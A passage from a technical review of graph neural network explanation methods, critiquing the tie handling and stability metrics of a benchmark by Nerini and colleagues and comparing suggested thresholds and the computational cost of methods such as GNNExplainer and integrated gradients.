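$$p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[C_{\text{ranked}}(k)<C_{\text{random}}(k)\big],$$

and the final score averages this over many random orders. A tie counts as a failure. If a share $t$ of the points tie, a random ranking scores $(1-t)/2$ on average instead of 0.5. With 14% ties, chance is 0.43, the same as GraphMask's result on node classification. If only one arc can affect a prediction, there is only one order of removal and every explainer scores 0. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge the problem with ties, but still advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5. Giving half credit for ties, as AUROC does, would restore 0.5 as the chance level.

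The stability score has a similar problem, because it compares the sizes of the edge weights and not their order. If one run gives two edges the weights 0.52 and 0.48, and the next gives them 0.48 and 0.52, the ranking has reversed but the stability is 0.96. GNNExplainer's weights often stay near 0.5 in a short run, so its high stability here is compatible with the weakly correlated rankings that Di Mauro and colleagues found.

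Nerini and colleagues offer these thresholds for practical use:

| Criterion | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|
| Edge stability | At least 0.8; 0.95 for regulatory reports |
| Edge pertinence | At least 0.6; above 0.7 as a target for classification with balanced classes |
| Edge compactness | No general value, because it depends on node degree |
| Time | Under 5 seconds; under 0.1–0.3 seconds for interactive use |

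Only Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution reach 0.6 for edge pertinence on all four types of task. GNNExplainer exceeds the stability threshold of 0.95 on all four, yet according to the same guidelines, its scores of 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance. Nerini and colleagues expect stability and running time to carry over to new data, but advise users to measure pertinence and compactness again, on 50 to 100 predictions at first and at least 200 before deployment.

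Three of the five authors work at research units of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and a fourth at the Anti Financial Crime Digital Hub. The bank's interests help explain the selection criteria. Each explainer had to handle node and edge tasks, support classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, GraphLIME, DEGREE (a decomposition method) and CLEAR (a counterfactual one). The software is proprietary, so outsiders can't simply rerun the comparison.

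The benchmark also has no graph-classification tasks, no GINs and no network deeper than two layers. In shallow, nearly linear models, an edge's gradient tends to match the effect of removing the edge, so a removal test favours gradient methods. The same ranking of methods may not hold for a deep GIN that makes predictions about molecules.

### Running costs

Running time depends on the hardware and the code, so counts of how often each method runs the model are easier to compare. The counts below are for one molecule with 31 bonds.

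| Method | Runs of the model for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Single removal of each bond | 32 forward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| GNNExplainer, 100 passes | 100 forward, 100 backward |
| GNNExplainer, five restarts | 500 forward, 500 backward |
| EdgeSHAPer, 100 repetitions | 12,400 forward |
| PGExplainer, after training | 1 forward |

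In Nerini and colleagues' timings, the simple gradient methods and LRP took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation, and GNNExplainer took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds. Integrated gradients took 0.7 to 1.3 seconds on three of the four task types, roughly 40 times as long as Input×Gradient, though the paper's text gives the difference as about 100 times.

Fifty points may not be enough for integrated gradients. Di Mauro and colleagues doubled the number of points until the scores summed to within 5% of the change in output, which took between 100 and 6,400 points for their models. At 6,400 points, integrated gradients requires far more computation than five GNNExplainer runs.

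Waiting time depends on whether the runs can be done in parallel as well as on how many there are. Single removals don't depend on each other, so a computer can process many altered graphs at once, while each GNNExplainer step needs the result of the one before. Removing each bond of a small molecule in turn also takes fewer runs than computing one GNNExplainer mask, but for an account with 10,000 transfers within reach of the prediction, the mask takes far fewer.
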